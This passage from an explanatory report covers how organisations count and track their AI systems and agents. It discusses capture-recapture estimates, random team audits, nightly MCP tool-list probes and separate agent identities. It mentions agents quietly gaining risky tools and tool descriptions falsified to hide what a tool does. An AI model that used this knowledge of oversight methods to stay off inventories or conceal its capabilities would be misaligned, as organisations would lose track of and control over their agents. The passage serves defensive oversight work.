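Failing to match records of the same system has the same effect. A repository may list the assistant as "receipt-helper" while the network log has only a laptop's number. If the company failed to match ten of the 60 shared systems, it would count 160 known systems and estimate a total of 216. The company also has to decide what counts as one system. The IRS had one entry for a model that three parts of the agency used to select tax returns for audit, but GAO thought each use should have its own entry.

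A third source, such as app permissions, helps show whether the first two tend to miss the same systems. It can't help find chatbots on private phones if no source covers those phones.

In a slower check that doesn't depend on the sources being independent, the company picks a few small teams at random, talks to everyone in them and goes through their invoices. If this turns up 20 systems and 12 were already on the list, the list covers about 60% of systems, so the 150 known systems suggest a total of about 250. With a sample of only 20 systems, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 190 to 390, but even the lower end is above the 180 from the formula. The interviews also show which kinds of system the searches miss.

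### Agents that change between counts

Capture-recapture also assumes that the population stays the same between the two counts, which is hard to defend for agents. The receipts assistant could gain a tool that lets it change customers' bank details. The model, the server and the name on the list would stay the same, but the assistant would be much more dangerous. A yearly list might not include the change for months. Tools are among the ten factors that AIVSS uses to score a flaw in an agent, so any existing scores for the assistant's flaws would also be out of date.

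Organisations can search for tool connections directly. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, and the protocol lets any program that connects request a list of available tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a probe that requests this list and records the tools' names and descriptions without running any of the tools. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports that, as of May, Censys had found 12,520 servers at 8,758 addresses, none of which required credentials to connect. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight used a similar method, and that the MCP specification makes authentication optional.

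The insurer could run the same probe inside its own network every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. A new tool called "update_bank_details" would stand out the next morning. The probe would miss the many MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent and have no network address, so the insurer would have to look for those in the settings of programs on staff computers. A tool's description may also be wrong, by accident or because somebody wants to hide what the tool does.

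Giving every agent its own identity would help. The receipts assistant, as the handler set it up, reads the mailbox with her permissions, so the mailbox's records show its activity as hers. With a separate identity, the assistant would appear separately in the access records, the insurer could see when its rights changed, and someone could switch it off without locking the handler out of her email.
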